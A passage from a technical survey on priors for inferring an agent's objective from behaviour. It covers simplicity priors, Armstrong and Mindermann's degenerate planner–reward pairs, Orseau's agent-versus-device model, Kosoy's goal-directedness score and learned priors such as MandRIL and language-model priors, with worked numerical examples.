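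If the coin objective takes 12 bits to describe and the edge objective takes 22, the prior odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the coin. With β = 2.2, each run in which the agent passes a moved coin and goes to the edge multiplies the odds of the edge objective by nine. Three such runs multiply them by 729 and four by 6,561, so the edge objective becomes more probable after the fourth run.

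Weighting candidates by description length also limits how much splitting an outcome into versions can change the probabilities. Suppose the agent can stop and get A, or continue and choose between B and C, and the candidates are three agents with equally long descriptions, one valuing A, one B and one C. If we split A into ten versions and add ten agents that each value only one version, equal weights on all thirteen candidates would give continuing a probability of 2/13. Under the simplicity prior, specifying one of ten versions takes about 3.3 extra bits, so the ten new candidates together weigh as much as one old one, and continuing has a probability of 1/2, as it would with a thousand versions.

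### Short in which language?

A language built around coordinates might express the edge objective briefly, as the largest possible x, but need a long definition of a coin. A language built around objects would have a basic symbol for the coin. If the edge objective is ten bits shorter than the coin objective in the first language and ten bits longer in the second, observers using the two languages will disagree about the odds by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

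A general result, the invariance theorem, limits such disagreements. A program in language B will run in language A once someone adds an interpreter, so

ℓ_A(R) ≤ ℓ_B(R) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter. The same c works for every R, but it can be as large as anyone likes. An analyst could even design a language in which a favourite objective is the single symbol 0.

The choice of programming language matters little for predicting behaviour in the long run. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) restates the standard bound. If the program that generates the behaviour is 100 bits long, the mixture of all programs gives any record at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the true program gives it. A clumsier language might lengthen the program to 150 bits, but over a million observations the loss per observation would still be tiny. The bound doesn't help when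 two objectives are observationally equivalent, because the choice of language sets the odds between them and no observation can change those odds.

The same problem affects a well-known measure of machine intelligence that weights environments by their simplicity. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows that the measure is unbiased only if its users restrict the choice of language.

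### When the planner is unknown too

So far, the observer has known how objectives lead to behaviour. But people make systematic mistakes, so a noisily rational model describes them poorly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that must infer both a person's objective and their way of choosing. They represent the way of choosing as a planner, p, a function that maps a reward function R to a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

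They also make the generous assumption that the AI already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every state. Moving the coin helped because it revealed a new part of the agent's policy, but here there is nothing left to reveal. The AI can only be uncertain about how to divide the known behaviour into wants and mistakes.

Without a prior over planners, the division is completely open. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and return π regardless. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of an objective is

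P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

with the sum over planners, and it has no value until someone supplies P(p).

An AI that acts on the inferred reward could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Write V_R(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward R. The regret of π is the best possible return minus V_R(π). Now add the regret of the same policy under R to its regret under −R:

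[max V_R − V_R(π)] + [−min V_R + V_R(π)] = max V_R − min V_R

The right-hand side is the largest regret that any policy could have under R. One of the two regrets on the left must be at least half of it. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R)

where the left-hand maximum is over rewards and the right-hand one is over both rewards and policies.

Suppose a household robot can serve tea or coffee, and each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to the person. A robot that always serves tea could have a regret of 2, the largest possible, while one that flips a coin has an expected regret of at most 1. No policy can guarantee an expected regret below 1 if every reward function remains possible.

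A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS wrote, in a published review of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), that this part of the paper added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem because the planner simply takes the place of the corrupted signal. The reviewer thought the main contribution was the next step, where Armstrong and Mindermann add a simplicity prior over pairs of planners and reward functions and find that it may not help.

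### Three short pairs

They construct three degenerate pairs, so called because each fits the policy while giving no useful account of what the person wants.

The indifferent pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that outputs the policy π whatever reward it receives, so under this explanation the person's behaviour is all reflex.

In the greedy pair, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function, R_π, gives 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other. Under this pair, the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing, so they never make a mistake.

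In the anti-greedy pair, the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is −R_π. Under this pair, the person hates everything they do and does it because they hate it.

An AI that adopted the indifferent pair would have no reason to help with anything. An AI that adopted the greedy pair would aim to keep the person acting exactly as before, mistakes included, and one that adopted the anti-greedy pair would try to prevent everything the person chooses to do.

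All three are almost as short as the shortest compatible pair. To see why, start from any compatible pair and apply its planner to its reward, which gives π. A few more instructions turn π into a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and output π" or "pay 1 for the action that π takes". Hence

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R), where K is description length and c is the cost of the extra instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable language as one in which c is small. The definition is necessary because some contrived language would make the sensible pair the shortest of all.

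The same construction reverses any objective. Let the planner −p treat a reward function as p would treat its negative. Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), the same policy as before, and adds only two minus signs to the description. For example, a competent agent that likes coins behaves identically to one that hates coins and gets every decision backwards.

Even a one-bit difference in description length can matter. If the AI's posterior probability is q for R and 1 − q for −R, its expected reward is (2q − 1)R, so the AI helps the person if q is above 1/2 and works against them if q is below it. Whether R or −R is shorter may depend on whether the description language uses rewards to maximise or costs to minimise.

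### The step without a proof

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible length, but not that the sensible pair is much longer. Under a prior of 2^(−ℓ), a small difference in length can make a large difference in probability. If the sensible pair were the shortest and each degenerate pair were 20 bits longer, the prior would favour the sensible pair over each of them by about a million to one. Together, the degenerate pairs could outweigh it only if there were about a million of them at that length.

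Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the minimum. One argument is that it contains a great deal of information about bias. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. One can also use the pair to calculate how far the person falls short of their own objective in every state. In the indifferent and greedy pairs this shortfall is always zero, and in the anti-greedy pair it is the same at every step. If the information about bias takes 100 bits beyond the policy, the prior odds against the sensible pair exceed 10³⁰ to 1.

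They also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about what is rational in well-known decision puzzles, sometimes even changing their own answers. So a pair that matches one person's judgements must include facts about that person. Finally, they point out that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring sensible preferences from behaviour, despite a long search.

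The NIPS reviewer at first found the conjecture under-supported and asked for limits on the constant c, since a large constant would make the results much less impressive. The reviewer accepted the case for the conjecture after reading the reply, but the conjecture has not been proved.

### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection to the conjecture compares it with physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate pairs of L and C also satisfy this equation, such as any C paired with a law that always produces E. If short degenerate pairs were enough to defeat Occam's razor, the razor would fail in physics too. Most people don't think it does, because they expect the real laws to be the shortest way to generate the history.

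The sensible pair might likewise be the shortest way to generate a person's policy. It would be long, since people are complicated, but so would the degenerate pairs, which have to contain the policy. If the shortest description of the policy is "this planner applied to this objective", every degenerate pair contains the sensible pair plus a wrapper. The information about bias would then add no length, because it would already be part of the shortest description of the policy.

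This objection seriously weakens the conjecture, though it doesn't affect the inequality above. The conjecture requires sensible pairs to be more complex than the shortest way of producing the same behaviour, so showing that they are complex is not enough. A defender can reply that nobody knows a short way to derive the facts about bias from the policy. That is some evidence for the conjecture, but how people's brains generate their behaviour is an empirical question.

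The objection is less successful against the reversed pair. One could also reverse parts of a physical theory so that the changes cancel, and physicists ignore such reversals because the predictions stay the same. An AI meant to help someone cannot ignore them, because it takes only the reward function from the pair and maximises it. Physicists can also test laws by setting up new initial conditions, but nobody can give a person a different reward function and watch what the same planner does with it. Developers can come closer with a trained system by training a copy on another reward, though this may also change its planner.

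### Charging for time

Perhaps length is the wrong measure of simplicity. A brain has to produce decisions quickly, so a prior could also penalise running time, as speed priors do. One measure that Armstrong and Mindermann consider is

Kt(p, R) = min [ℓ(program for p) + ℓ(program for R) + log(running time)]

The indifferent pair does just as well on this measure. Its planner doesn't use the reward, so it runs about as fast as π. The greedy planner compares all available actions, so if there are four, it runs π four times. With logarithms to base 2, that adds only two bits. If planners can read the program for the reward function, they can avoid adding even these two bits by detecting R_π and running π once.

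Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because the indifferent pair has the shortest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very short planner. Requiring the planner and reward to have similar lengths would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

Speed priors could still affect the conjecture. A very short but extremely slow program might generate a person's policy indirectly, for instance by simulating a universe in which somebody has written it down. A penalty on running time would rule out such programs and make it more plausible that the sensible pair is the best way to generate the behaviour.

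### Assumptions about planners

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions to supply the prior over planners that the theorem shows is missing. These are assumptions about what people want or how well they choose, and no amount of behaviour can establish them. The two observe that people regularly judge each other's preferences and errors, and often agree. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, they conclude that people must share such assumptions.

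Noisy rationality is an assumption of this kind, although most IRL papers present it as a modelling choice. It eliminates the indifferent pair, because a noisily rational agent with zero reward would choose at random, and it also eliminates the anti-greedy pair and all other reversed pairs. It does not eliminate R_π, because following π is also optimal for a far-sighted agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step for doing so. A preference for short reward functions can then help rule out R_π, which is about as long as the policy itself. The objective of winning at Go, for example, is short even if a policy that plays well takes millions of network weights.

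Assuming strict noisy rationality would lead us to misread systematic errors, so the assumption may need to be looser. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit the errors in the data. Banning the three degenerate pairs would not solve the problem, because each has countless near-copies.

Another possible assumption is that the observer can see the agent's internal algorithm. In one example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls. She may want to win money, and expect to win because few hands can beat hers. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, and infer from his confident play that he holds one of those few hands. Her algorithm would show which explanation is correct, provided the observer has correctly identified what its variables represent. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it does not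 cover this evidence, which researchers can obtain more easily for a trained system than for a person.

### Agents and devices

If R_π is long and a goal such as winning at Go is short, a prior could favour objectives that explain a lot of behaviour for their length. Orseau and colleagues do something close to this for any system whose inputs and outputs an observer can record. They compare describing the system as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, with describing it as an agent, which tries to maximise a utility function u but sometimes makes mistakes.

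In their agent model, an agent picks a best action with probability 1 − ε, and some other action with probability ε. They give every ε between 0 and 1 the same prior density and average over it. If the system chose a best action in T⁺ of T steps, and there is exactly one best action out of A each time, their likelihood becomes

π_u = (1/(A − 1))^(T − T⁺) × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)]

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. Suppose a system makes ten choices between two actions. If all ten are best for u, the likelihood is 1/11. If nine are, it falls to 1/110, and with five it is 1/2,772.

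The likelihood of the agent description, M_g, is the sum of w_u × π_u over utility functions, and M_d is the corresponding sum over devices. Starting from even odds,

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The weights can be 2^(−ℓ), but the experiments use simpler ones. In a grid with four coloured balloons, each candidate agent wants one balloon, and all the agents have equal weight. The candidate devices react only to their last move and the contents of the next square. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better explanation.

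| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds also favour an agent for the slow path, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would have been unlikely to reach it. In another trial, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent description scored better than the device description only after Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change along the way, which improved its score from 92.1 to 30.3.

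These experiments leave out R_π, since the only possible goals are balloons. If R_π were included with weight 2^(−ℓ), it would lose to a plain device that follows π, because its likelihood would be 1/(T + 1) instead of 1 and it would need a few extra bits. Zero utility does worse because it predicts random behaviour. The device description replaces the indifferent pair, so an observer can conclude that a system has no goal worth naming.

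The anti-greedy pair is harder to remove. Under −R_π, the three actions that π didn't take are all best and the one it took is a mistake. An agent with ε = 1 makes that mistake every time. Since the uniform prior gives ε near 1 as much weight as ε near 0, R_π and −R_π have exactly the same likelihood. In one-step choices between two actions, every u ties with −u for the same reason. Limiting ε to less than 1/2 would favour R_π by about 2,000 to 1 after ten choices, but that limit would itself be a normative assumption.

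If devices have weights that depend on length alone, the agent description can never be favoured over the device description by more than a fixed factor. This is because "work out the best policy for u and follow it" is a short program, so the device description can imitate any agent with a fixed number of extra bits. Speed priors weaken this effect by penalising the device for the computation that planning takes. Orseau and colleagues note that these priors may go too far, since the agent's planning is not penalised, and suggest changing the agent's weights to 2^(−2ℓ(u)) to compensate.

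*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a related approach and rates how goal-directed a decision is by how accurately a utility function can predict it.

### Kosoy's score for a utility function

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way for an AI to identify its user and then work out what the user wants. For an agent that follows policy G*, the probability of a utility function U is

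P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

where the policy π in the denominator is random, drawn from a fixed distribution ξ. The numerator favours short utility functions. The denominator is the chance that a random policy would do at least as well by U as the agent does, so U scores highly if the agent is unusually good at achieving it. A goal that takes 30 bits to describe, and that one random policy in 2¹⁰⁰ would achieve as well, gets a score of 2⁷⁰.

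The next table compares the degenerate pairs' reward functions under both constructions, for a system that makes T choices among four actions and always follows π.

| Utility function | Likelihood, uniform ε | Random policies that do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4^(−T)/(T + 1) | All |
| R_π | 1/(T + 1) | Only those that act identically |
| −R_π | 1/(T + 1) | All |
| A short goal with one best action each time, always taken | 1/(T + 1) | Very few |

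Zero utility scores 2^(−K), which is close to 1 because its description is so short. A real goal scores higher if the agent's success at it is rarer, in bits, than the goal's description is long. The reward −R_π scores low because every policy does at least as well by it as the agent does and its description is as long as the policy. Reversing a goal that the agent pursues well lowers the score by far more than the length of two minus signs would, because nearly every policy does at least as well as the agent on the reversed goal.

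The score of R_π depends on ξ. Suppose a user makes 1,000 two-way choices and their policy takes 400 bits to describe. If ξ gives every sequence of choices the same probability, only one random policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ matches the user's, and R_π, at 410 bits, scores 2⁵⁹⁰. A 30-bit goal that one random policy in 2²⁰⁰ achieves as well as the user does scores only 2¹⁷⁰, so the method would conclude that the user most wants to act exactly as they do.

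If ξ favours short policies instead, the agent's own policy has a probability of about 2^(−400) and R_π scores about 2^(−10). The 30-bit goal could still score 2⁷⁰ if policies that do equally well have a total probability of 2^(−100). But favouring short policies without penalising computation creates the same problem as with devices. "Follow the best policy for U" is a short description of a very good policy, so no goal could score more than some fixed constant.

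An earlier definition of Kosoy's addresses this directly. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are beliefs ζ about the environment and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by U satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

Here C is a complexity measure that counts computing time and memory as well as length, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the beliefs ζ are from a simplicity prior ζ₀. Describing a policy that does as well as the agent must therefore take at least g bits more than describing what the agent believes and wants. All the degenerate reward functions fail this test. R_π is as complex as π, and under zero and −R_π even the simplest policy does as well as the agent. A time penalty thus matters here, although it did not help against the indifferent pair. Kosoy later found a version without the penalty, which works because no program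 can compute the best policy for beliefs as rich as the simplicity prior.

Neither construction refutes Armstrong and Mindermann. Kosoy's score separates U from −U by assuming that agents tend to be good at getting what they want, and behaviour alone cannot establish that.

The assumption can also lead to the wrong objective when errors are systematic. Suppose a shopper makes 100 two-way choices and gets 20 of them wrong in the same way, because goods near the till look cheaper than they are. Under Orseau and colleagues' likelihood, the shopper's real objective has to account for 20 mistakes, which makes the record C(100, 20) times less probable than under one under which every choice is correct, a difference of about 69 bits. If adding "and likes to buy things near the till" takes fewer bits than that, inference with a simplicity prior will favour the objective that includes it. A longer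 record with the same error rate strengthens the case for the wrong objective, because explaining the errors as mistakes takes more bits while the extra clause stays the same length.

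## Priors learned from related tasks and domain knowledge

A household robot that has learned how much a person minds mud on the rug can predict how much they mind mud on the sofa only if its prior links the two preferences.

Other people can supply the link. Suppose the robot has worked for ten people who minded mud on the rug, and nine of them also minded it on the sofa. Let q be the share of rug-minders who mind about sofas too, and give q a uniform prior. After these ten people, the average of q is

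(9 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 0.83

so the robot gives the next rug-minder an 83% chance of minding mud on the sofa. Without the earlier people it would have said 50%, and with a record of 90 out of 100 it would say 89%.

The calculation works only because the robot saw the earlier people deal with sofas. If every record covered only rugs, q would keep its uniform prior no matter how many people the robot worked for. ExPerior has the same limit.

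Most of the methods below infer what a person wants, though researchers often test them on simulated experts. If the methods were used to infer a trained system's objective, other trained systems would serve as the related tasks for learning the prior.

### Several tasks at once

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, apply the same idea to whole reward functions. They assume that each task's reward function comes from a shared distribution with unknown parameters η, and they put a prior on η as well, called a hyperprior. Leaving aside the demonstrators' reliability, the posterior is

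P(η, R₁, …, Rₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ) ∝ P(η) × P(R₁ | η) P(D₁ | R₁) × … × P(Rₙ | η) P(Dₙ | Rₙ)

The method takes a demonstration from each task, the transition probabilities and the hyperprior. It estimates η and all the reward functions together, so each demonstration affects the reward estimates for the other tasks through η. It produces a posterior for every task. The tasks can also be the same job done by different people with different preferences.

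Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a Dirichlet distribution as their reward prior, so rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 across states. This fixes the scale, so the observer can't mistake large rewards for a high β. A second version of the method doesn't use β. It infers the demonstrator's policy from the record, then weights reward functions using a prior on how far demonstrators fall short of the best policy. This prior favours reward functions under which the inferred policy is close to the best one. They consider such a prior easier to justify than an exponential choice rule.

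One experiment used 20 tasks generated from a two-level model, with 50 steps of noisily rational behaviour simulated for each demonstration. Inference with a single-level model led to policies better than the demonstrators' own. The two-level model did better still, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations. Assuming one reward function for all the demonstrations made performance slowly worse as more were added. The experiment favoured the two-level model because the tasks came from the kind of shared distribution it assumes.

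### A learned starting point

Sampling from a full posterior is hard when the reward function is a neural network that reads images. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn good starting values, θ, for the network's parameters. Their method, MandRIL, takes in demonstrations from many training tasks and splits each task's demonstrations into two sets. It takes a gradient step from θ on the first set,

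φ = θ − α∇L₁(θ)

where L₁ is the negative log-probability of those demonstrations under Ziebart and colleagues' path model. It then adjusts θ so that φ explains the second set well. For a new task, a few gradient steps from θ on a few demonstrations should then give a good reward function.

A starting point works as a prior because a few steps can't move the parameters far. Take a single weight and suppose the loss is ½h(φ − w)², where w is the value the demonstrations favour and h measures how strongly they favour it. Each step multiplies the distance from w by 1 − αh, so after k steps

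φ = w + (1 − αh)ᵏ × (θ − w)

Under a Gaussian prior with mean θ and variance v, the most probable weight is

w + (θ − w) / (1 + hv)

Stopping after k steps is equivalent to using a prior with variance v when 1 + hv = (1 − αh)⁻ᵏ. With h = 1 and α = 0.1, five steps correspond to a prior variance of 0.69, and twenty steps to 7.2. Xu and colleagues note that the equivalence is only a coarse approximation for deep networks.

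If the demonstrations carry no information about a weight, h is zero and the weight stays at its starting value θ. Under the path model, the difference between the coin and edge weights stayed at its starting value for this reason. MandRIL uses other tasks to choose the starting values, which helps if some of those tasks separated the two features.

Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL on navigation from overhead images. Each task used three of 100 objects, one as the goal and two as obstacles, and the agent also preferred some kinds of terrain. The researchers moved the objects before testing, so memorising the demonstrated path would not help. Training a network from scratch was the only alternative that matched MandRIL, and it needed 20 or more demonstrations.

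A harder test used 1,413 household tasks in which a simulated agent either went somewhere or fetched an object and took it somewhere else. Xu and colleagues trained on 1,004 of them. The table shows success rates on the rest. Every row except the last used five demonstrations per task.

| Method | Fetching, familiar houses | Navigating, familiar houses | Fetching, new houses | Navigating, new houses |
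|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Pre-trained on the average task | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| MandRIL, no demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

The learned prior adds eight to ten percentage points for fetching and one to three for navigating. The paper's overall figures for familiar houses, 77.3% for MandRIL and 65.4% for training from scratch, suggest a larger gain than these results by task support. MandRIL's total would be about 72% if it were calculated with the mix of tasks implied by the other methods' totals. Pre-training on the average task used the same data and did worse than no pre-training, so related tasks can hurt when a method learns the wrong thing from them.

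### Rewards that resemble their neighbours

An analyst without records of other tasks may still know that similar states tend to have similar rewards. In Ramachandran and Amir's adventure games, a state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. Once the player has the treasure, the door no longer matters, so states that differ only in the door should have nearly equal rewards. The two express this with an Ising prior, which physicists devised to model magnets:

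P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. The analyst specifies which states are neighbours and sets J and H. In the resulting posterior, evidence about one state also changes the estimates for nearby states. With the signs as printed, J must be negative for the prior to favour similar values in neighbouring states.

Suppose each reward is either 1 or −1, H is 0 and J is −0.5. In a chain of states, neighbours then have the same reward with probability 0.73, states two steps apart with probability 0.61, and states five steps apart with probability 0.51. Knowing one state's reward therefore helps predict the rewards of nearby states but helps little with distant ones. This prior beat two independent priors, one uniform and one Gaussian, in dungeons that Ramachandran and Amir stocked from a database of common-sense knowledge.

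In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the fixed list of neighbours with a measure of similarity that the method learns. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions that makes the values at any set of points jointly Gaussian. Here the covariance between the rewards of two states with features x and x′ is

σ² exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

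with the sum over features. If there is one feature with λ = 1 and the prior mean is zero, a state with a known reward of 2 leads the observer to expect 1.76 in a state that differs from it by 0.5, and 0.27 in one that differs by 2. A λ of zero means that the feature has no effect on the reward.

The method uses demonstrations and features to estimate the λ's together with the rewards at a selection of states. It then predicts the reward of any state with known features, including states in new environments. A penalty of Σ log(1 + λᵢ) discourages the use of many features.

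The penalty can't determine which of two inseparable features matters. If an agent's distance from the coin always equals its distance from the edge, the covariances depend only on the sum of the two λ's. If that sum is 2, the penalty is log 3 (1.10) when one feature has all of it and 2 log 2 (1.39) when they share it equally. The lower penalty favours a single feature, but it is the same whether that feature is the coin or the edge.

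Levine and colleagues tested their method on two tasks chosen to be hard for rewards that are weighted sums of features, which most competing methods assumed. The first used 32-by-32 grids scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was positive near both of two particular colours, negative near only the first and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, the learned reward did as well as the true one, even in new grids with the objects in other places. The second task was a simulated highway, where the demonstrators drove as fast as they could but slowed down near police. With discrete features, the method was only modestly better than competing methods on the original highway, but much better on new ones. In new environments the method uses only the Gaussian process's mean prediction, although the process also gives a variance that a robot could use to tell when to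 be careful.

### The state people leave behind

A robot can learn something about a person before it watches them do anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If s₀ is the state in which the robot first finds the room, its likelihood is

P(s₀ | R) = Σ P(path | R)

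with the sum over all the paths by which a noisily rational person with reward function R could have produced s₀.

For example, suppose someone who doesn't care about a vase breaks it on one trip in five, and someone who does care breaks it on one trip in a hundred. The probability that the vase survives ten trips is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 in the first case and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 in the second. Finding it intact multiplies the odds that the person cares by about 8.4.

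The method takes as input the observed state, the transition probabilities, a list of features, the number of steps the person has acted, and a prior over the starting state. It returns the most probable reward weights under a Gaussian prior. The robot adds these to a multiple of the reward its user specifies, so the inferred weights fill in what the user forgot to mention.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* compares the method with two rules that penalise change, using five small grid worlds. The method succeeded in four of them. In one, the user specified no reward, and the robot inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more apples, which neither penalty could do. In another, someone had used a battery to keep a toy train running. The robot inferred that the person wanted the train to run and that they disliked batteries, because either would explain the missing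 battery.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence of the person's preferences, and the robot broke it, whereas robots using either penalty did not. Replacing the person's known starting point with a uniform prior over starting points fixed the problem, because the shortest route from some of those points would have gone through the vase. The added uncertainty helped only because the method then treated the person as having had chances to break the vase, which they never had.

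The inference also depends on the assumed number of steps. If it is too small, almost any objective could explain the room. If it is too large, the robot infers that someone who picked two apples in 100 steps can't want apples much. The method also misses preferences that the world satisfies without human effort, such as the wish for oxygen in the atmosphere.

The original algorithm has to enumerate the possible pasts, which is feasible only in small worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained networks to work backwards from a state. In a physics simulator, their algorithm reproduced a specific skill from a single state sampled from the optimal policy for that skill.

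### Priors in words and code

Language models contain a good deal of common sense about what people care about, and researchers have begun to use it as a prior over a person's objective. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, study a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A language model reads the user's instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and lists which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then minimises

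−log P(D | R) + λ × penalty

where the penalty measures how much the reward changes when an irrelevant number changes. This is equivalent to finding the most probable reward under a prior proportional to exp(−λ × penalty), so λ sets how much the training relies on the language model's judgement.

Hwang and colleagues built 242 simulated preferences by making each of five features attractive, unattractive or irrelevant. A reward model that used language only as an extra input required 4.7 times as many demonstrations, on average, to reach comparable performance.

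They also tried a hard version that deletes the numbers judged irrelevant. It worked with perfect relevance lists but did poorly with the language model's lists, especially as the number of demonstrations increased. The soft penalty still performed well with those lists. Deleting a number gives zero prior probability to every objective that depends on it, which is risky when instructions are vague. For commands like "Stay away", the language model had to guess the missing object by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. Its guesses included the right instruction 76% of the time, and the resulting lists left out 12% of the relevant numbers.

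Language models can also propose the candidate objectives. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use one in an evolutionary search for a reward function, written as code, that accounts for an expert's trajectories. People can read and check the code, but the search doesn't give a probability for each candidate. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures uncertainty about which parts of a generated reward need more work, but its method is for designing rewards, not inferring them from behaviour.

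*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) starts from a small set of generated features and learns their weights from preferences between imagined trajectories. An imagined trajectory is a list of feature values sampled from their feasible ranges, and it may be physically impossible. The version that assumes error-free answers picks pairs where the reward functions that fit the earlier answers disagree about which trajectory is better. In CoinRun, such a pair could compare getting the coin without reaching the edge with reaching the edge without getting the coin, a choice that no training level offers.

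In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied the goals people set themselves by asking participants to invent games in a virtual child's bedroom. They translated 98 of the games by hand into short programs that compute a score. The games involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. A simplicity prior would give the two stacking goals similar probability, since "stack the balls" is about as short as "stack the blocks".

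To capture such regularities, they scored each program by a weighted sum of 89 features, including its size and how feasible its conditions looked in recordings of people playing in the room. They fitted the weights so that human games scored higher than copies with randomly altered parts, then searched for new programs with high scores. In a test with 100 raters, generated games of the same types as human games were statistically indistinguishable from them on all seven scales. Generated games of new types scored about 1.4 points lower than human games for human-likeness on a five-point scale. Sampling from the programming language's grammar alone produced much worse games.

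Davidson and colleagues suggest using goal programs as a prior for inferring what someone is trying to do, but they haven't tested this. Their score is not a probability, so an analyst would have to convert it into one. The score also favours typical games, and higher-scoring games tended to be rated less creative. Yet half of the 126 structures in the human games appeared only once, so a prior built from this score could give too little weight to unusual goals, which are the ones an assistant is least likely to guess.

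Some goals are also harder to express as programs than others. Davidson and colleagues doubt that "I want to do well in school" has an obvious translation into code. Natural language can express it easily, but it allows many wordings of one objective, and a prior that counts each wording separately would double count that objective, as with "the right edge" and "the far end of the level".

Scientist AI, a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would track the probabilities of hypotheses stated in natural language. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, lists the choice of language for the prior as an open problem, along with consistency within and between hypotheses. Consistency requires, for example, that "the agent wants the coin" be at least as probable as "the agent wants the coin and avoids the edge". The agenda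 also notes that natural language is prone to inconsistencies and that formal arguments are easier to check. The proposed sampling method should draw hypotheses in proportion to a score, but nobody yet knows how to verify efficiently that it does.

### When the new objective comes from elsewhere

All these methods assume that the new objective resembles the ones used to build the prior. Xu and colleagues explicitly require new tasks to come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Priors built from domain knowledge depend on a similar assumption, but draw on the analyst's experience instead of a dataset.

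Suppose the household robot has worked for 98 people who minded mud on the rug, and all of them also minded it on the sofa. By the earlier calculation, it gives the next such person a 99/100 chance of minding mud on the sofa. But this person keeps an old sofa for the dog. Each time they let the muddy dog climb onto it, the odds that they mind fall by a factor of nine, as in the coin example.

| Robot's prior | Before any evidence | After one such choice | After two | After three |
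|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from 98 people | 99% | 92% | 55% | 12% |
| No information | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Learned, with a 10% chance that the person is different | 94% | 64% | 16% | 2% |

After two contrary choices, the robot with the learned prior still puts the probability that the person minds above 50%, and may keep shooing the dog away. For most people like the first 98, the same prior would have been right from the start. The last row allows a 10% chance that the records don't apply to this person, in which case the robot falls back on 50%. This gives up a little of the learned prior's advantage, but the robot corrects itself one choice sooner.

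An auditor who learned a prior from earlier AI systems would face the same problem if developers had since changed how they train them.

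## Which goals training selects

The developers of a trained system know which training data, reward and learning algorithm shaped its objective, and a prior over what the system is pursuing should take that into account. Most current systems are trained with some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a neural network's weights in many small steps to improve performance on samples of the training data. Many settings of the weights would perform equally well, and SGD's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some of them more often than others. These arguments apply only to trained systems, because nobody has a comparable record of how a person's goals formed.

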